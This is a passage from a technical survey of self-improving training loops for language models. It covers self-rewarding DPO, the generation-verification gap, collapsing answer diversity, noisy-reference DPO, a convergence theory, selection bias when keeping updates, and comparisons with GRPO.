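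|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With the previous model as the reference, the third round helped only when no labels were reversed. When 10% or 30% were reversed, it undid part of the second round's gain. Merging prevented this loss, but its advantage was 6.9 points with no labels reversed and 5.7 points with 30% reversed, so most of the benefit probably does not come from reducing the harm from wrong labels. With 50% reversed, the labels carry no information, and neither method beat the starting model.

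Slower drift cannot explain the whole gain over the ordinary loop. Averaging the models equally also slows drift, but it reached only 63.7% with 10% of labels reversed, so the learned weights account for more than half of that gain. Robust DPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed error rate, reached 65.9% in the same comparison without merging. Fu and Xue did not report results with the first model as the reference in every round, which would have been the simplest alternative. They also reversed labels at random, whereas a self-judge's errors would probably push every merged model in the same direction.

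### When a model can no longer find its own mistakes

A loop can improve a model only while its labels separate better answers from worse ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers a model accepts when checking its own output, minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and, when checking its own answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 75% are right, which is a gap of 15 points over the model's overall accuracy. If training raises that accuracy to 75% and the model's checking stays the same, the next gap is 11 points, and the one after that is 7. The gap shrinks because fewer mistakes remain to be removed. It shrinks faster if the remaining mistakes are ones the model cannot recognise.

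In the experiments, the gap did fall faster. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, mostly by fine-tuning each model on its accepted answers. The gap was close to zero after two or three rounds, falling at about the same rate for all sizes, and after just one round when the models gave a "Correct" or "Incorrect" verdict without reasoning first. For the 7B and 14B models, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap, because training had also taught them to put the final answer in the required format. A large first gain can therefore overstate how much a model has learned from its own judgements.

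The size of the gap depends on the task. Qwen-2-72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was below 0.3 points, since checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. The same model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, and its gap there was 17 points. The 7B model had no gap on sudoku, even though solutions are easy to check in principle.

Better checking somewhat raises the limit on the gains. For Qwen-2-72B, the gap was 2.5 points with a yes-or-no check, 2.1 with a numerical score, and 3.4 when an answer had to pass both. Using a larger model as the checker also widened the gap, as one would expect if it detects mistakes that the smaller model both makes and misses.

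### Candidates that grow alike

Training makes the policy's usual answers more probable, so the candidates for each prompt become less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The model had become more reliable on problems it often solved, but it no longer produced some right answers that it had previously produced only rarely.

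Such losses matter because the model can learn a solution in a later round only if it appears among that round's candidates. A set of 50 samples will include a problem's right answer 92% of the time if that answer has a probability of 5%, but only 22% of the time if training lowers the probability to 0.5%. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognise some rare right answers, rejects them, and converges on a wrong one.

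A model's outputs can lose variety even when the labels come from an answer key. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply during mathematics training with every method that refreshed its samples. The fall was smaller for chat requests scored by a reward model. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss did not reliably keep the entropy stable.

The two answers in each pair become more alike as the candidates do. In their work on temporal self-rewarding, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers in every round of ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B. Over four rounds, the average difference between the two scores fell to about a ninth of its initial value, and the model's internal vectors for the two answers became more similar.

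They also prove that training weakens when the chosen and rejected answers have similar vectors, because the push towards one and the push away from the other nearly cancel. The remaining gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the two vectors. However, an optimiser such as AdamW rescales small gradients, so the policy may keep changing. It would then be learning from close comparisons, whose labels are the least reliable.

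Their remedy takes the two answers in each pair from different stages of training. In each round, the current model and the first model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all of them. The lowest-scored of the fourteen becomes the rejected answer. The current model's best answer is the initial chosen answer, and DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model. The temporary model writes seven more answers, and its best one replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

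Two of these double rounds gave Llama-3.1-8B an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for four ordinary rounds with a similar amount of computation. The gain may not last over many more rounds. The first model's mistakes become less relevant as the policy improves, and the policy can lower the loss just by learning to sound unlike the first model. The current model still provides every score, so the wider contrast does not correct its biases.

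### Relabelling and added noise

Self-play fine-tuning, which pairs a dataset's answer with the model's own, also stalls early. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) investigates why, using Zephyr-7B. In each round, GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers at least as highly as the dataset's, so many of the preference labels were wrong or arbitrary. After the first round, the model also gave its new answers almost the same log-probabilities as its previous ones, a sign that it was hardly changing.

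Their method, DNPO, has two parts. In the first, GPT-4o-mini scores both answers from 0 to 100, and the higher-scored one becomes the chosen answer. These labels can be debatable. For example, one prompt asks for a review of a clothing item that "you recently bought". The dataset's answer says that it cannot buy clothes, while Zephyr's describes a made-up blouse. Yang and colleagues count Zephyr's answer as the better one.

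The second part adds noise to the reference model's token scores for the rejected answer. A small extra layer, trained along with the policy, trains to reduce the margin by setting the amount of noise, while the policy trains to increase it. If the noise lowers the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer by 20, the margin starts at −20 instead of 0, and with a beta of 0.1 the pair's weight rises from 0.050 to 0.088. The policy also has to raise the margin by 20 more to reach the same loss, so the noise in effect loosens the regularisation.

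Yang and colleagues justify the noise by saying that the margin is already large when a round begins, which leaves little gradient. The difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the two answers is large, but the loss subtracts the reference model's difference from it. The reference model is a copy of the policy at that point, so the margin is zero. The noise may help by allowing more movement rather than by restoring a lost gradient.

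DNPO raised Zephyr's average over six benchmarks from 58.7% to 61.2%, while ordinary self-play reached 59.6% after its first round and then fell back to about 58.6%. On Llama-3.2-3B, DNPO raised the average from 51.4% to 52.8%, while self-play ended at 51.7%. The noise contributed most in the first round after the warm-up, and the relabelling in the second, when the model's answers most often beat the dataset's. In the last round, GPT-4o-mini preferred DNPO's answers to self-play's by 57.5% to 28.1%, but it had also supplied the training labels, so the benchmarks are better evidence. DNPO's dependence on an outside judge also means that the method is no longer self-contained.

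### A theory of why self-rewarding works

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the first mathematical guarantee for a loop of this kind over several rounds. The paper replaces the judge with a simpler reward, the policy's own log-probability of the answer. Each round draws $n$ pairs from the current policy, which is also the reference model, and fits the difference in implicit reward within each pair to the difference in log-probability.

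The proof assumes that the family of models contains the best policy for each round and that beta is small. Three further quantities enter the result:

- $c$, the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely answer, over all prompts
- $\gamma$, the smallest lead in log-probability of the most likely answer over the runner-up
- $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the first model's probability for its most likely answer, which is large when that model is unsure

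After $T$ rounds, there may still be prompts on which the model gives its most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With high probability, the share of such prompts is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,q^{\,T-1}}}\right), \qquad q = 1+\sqrt{nc}$$

The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which is why, according to Fu and colleagues, self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. They also show that, in the worst case, a single round starting from a low-confidence model fails on a share of prompts that is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$.

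By the paper's own definitions, extra rounds have only a small benefit, at most halving the bound, apart from constant factors. This is because the minimum $c$ includes the first model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$ and the second term cannot exceed the first. The bound is also weak for long answers. If a model's most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and $1/\sqrt{c}$, a factor in the first term, is about 190.

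The guarantee concerns confidence and not correctness. With this reward, the best policy for the next round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With a beta of 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If three answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the most likely one rises to 66%, then 87%, then 98% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. With a beta of 0.1, one round raises it above 99%.

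A prompted judge can give its highest score to an answer that the policy rarely writes, which the log-probability reward never does. Judges also often favour longer answers, whereas log-probability is usually higher for shorter ones. The theory removes this difference by giving all answers the same length. It therefore does not explain the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model used a rubric-based judge and, in every round, wrote longer answers and won more comparisons. The theory fits majority voting better, because the most common answer also wins there whether or not it is correct.

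### Deciding whether to keep an update

After each round, the developer has to decide whether the new model is better than the old one. If the test is small, some updates will win by luck, and the winning score will be too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies this effect in loops where a model rewrites its own instructions instead of its parameters. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites, scores them on $n$ examples, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. All 20 rounds use the same examples.

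On 16 examples, the measured accuracy of an instruction with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points. If four such instructions had independent errors, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. With 256 examples, the excess would be about 3 points. Scoring all instructions on the same examples makes the errors more alike and reduces the excess, but reusing the examples in later rounds adds to it.

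Hu and Tang checked every final instruction on 600 examples that the loop had never used. The table gives the results for TREC, a task of sorting questions into 50 types, with two Qwen2.5 models. The stricter rules were:

- a McNemar test, which accepts a rewrite only if its lead is statistically significant at the 5% level
- select-then-confirm, which picks a rewrite on one half of the examples and requires it to win on the other half
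- a threshold calibrated on earlier runs, which takes into account how often rewrites are harmful

| Rule and number of examples | 1.5B: real gain | 1.5B: final score too high by | 7B: real gain | 7B: final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better, 16 | 13.7 points | 17.3 points | 14.0 points | 16.6 points |
| Keep if better, 256 | 24.2 points | 1.4 points | 20.4 points | 1.3 points |
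| McNemar test, 16 | 6.3 points | 5.9 points | 1.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Select-then-confirm, 16 | 15.8 points | 11.3 points | 7.6 points | 17.5 points |
| Calibrated threshold, 16 | 12.4 points | 13.9 points | 11.5 points | 16.8 points |

The McNemar test was the most cautious rule. With 16 examples, it accepted two rewrites in eight runs of the smaller model and one in eight runs of the larger, and it missed most of the available improvement. Over all four combinations of model and task, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below the simple rule of keeping whatever scored better, and the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below it. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither rule helped, possibly because a lucky score also sets a higher score for later rewrites to beat, which automatically makes the simple rule stricter.

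Using 256 examples instead of 16 worked much better on TREC but required 16 times as much scoring. It did not clearly increase the real gain on GSM8K. When sorting bank customers' messages, the smaller model's score on its 16 examples rose by 12.5 points while its real accuracy fell by 0.6.

A separate test can give an unbiased estimate of the total gain with less computation than a stricter rule. Scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 unused examples removed the average bias and took a tenth of the computation needed to score the candidates in a loop with 16 examples. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

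The same arithmetic applies to choosing the best of several rounds of DPO, although Hu and Tang did not test that. With a win rate of 20% on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval, the standard error is 1.4 points. If four rounds were equally good, the highest score would be up to about 1.5 points above their true win rate. Differences of that size between rounds, or between settings tuned on the same benchmark, are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

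### Rounds compared with continuous training

Online reinforcement learning has no separate rounds, because the policy trains on answers it has just generated. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each answer's score, and makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less probable.

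To separate the effect of the loss from that of fresh samples, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both losses and varied how often they updated the model that generates answers for DPO. They trained separate models for mathematics, using an answer checker to score answers, and for chat, using a reward model.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
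|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| DPO on a fixed set of answers | 53.7% | 28.8% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 31.4% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7% | 32.9% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 33.6% | 75.2% |

Fresh samples mattered much more than the choice of loss. On mathematics, the differences between the last three rows are within the margin of error, and refreshing the samples only every 100 updates gave 58.9% on MATH500. On chat requests, 32 updates covered the whole set of prompts, and refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable. This suggests that rounds of several passes through the data are too long when the labels come from a reward model.

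Other findings also apply to training over successive rounds. The NLL term, which Pang and colleagues had called necessary, did not help here because the chosen answers lost little probability without it. DPO runs often diverged suddenly, though less often with a larger stabilising constant in the optimiser. Training on chat prompts alone cut MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and maths prompts together raised it to 57.3% and still improved chat.

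Zhang and colleagues compared iterative DPO with DPO on a fixed dataset, using small Pythia models and the same preference data. They found that iterative DPO did better partly because of the separate preference model used for labelling, and not only because of fresh samples. The preference model was more accurate on new answers than the policy's implicit reward. When they trained the policy on the preference model's probabilities for the original pairs, without sampling new answers, it performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. A self-rewarding loop has no separate preference model, so it may lack this part of the advantage.

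When majority votes replace an answer key, GRPO and vote-weighted preference pairs treat uncertain labels differently. Suppose eight samples give one answer five times and three other answers once each. If GRPO scores the majority answer 1 and the rest 0, each majority solution gets an advantage of 1 − 5/8 = 0.375, and the five together get 1.875. If seven of the eight samples agree, the total is only 0.875. This form of GRPO therefore reinforces the majority answer most when about half the samples agree, which is often where the majority is least reliable. Prasad and colleagues instead give a pair more weight when the majority is larger, with 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Neither method learns from a unanimous vote or can detect a wrong majority.

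Online training also recomputes the vote after every update, so a wrong majority can strengthen itself within a single run. Training in rounds keeps the labels fixed until the next round, which gives the developer a chance to check them, but it can also continue using labels that no longer match the current policy's majority vote. The published results for the two approaches come from different models and problems, so they do not show which handles wrong majorities better.

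Since 2025, most work on problems with checkable answers has used reinforcement learning, and some self-judging methods, including J-Zero and *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, now use it too. Pair-based training remains common in research on chat preferences and on when a model should refuse, and where a fixed set of good answers exists, as in the programming experiments of Cai and colleagues. It needs less memory per update than GRPO because it trains on only two answers per prompt. The answers can also be generated in parallel if the samples do not have to be refreshed after every update, which helps more with larger models and longer answers.
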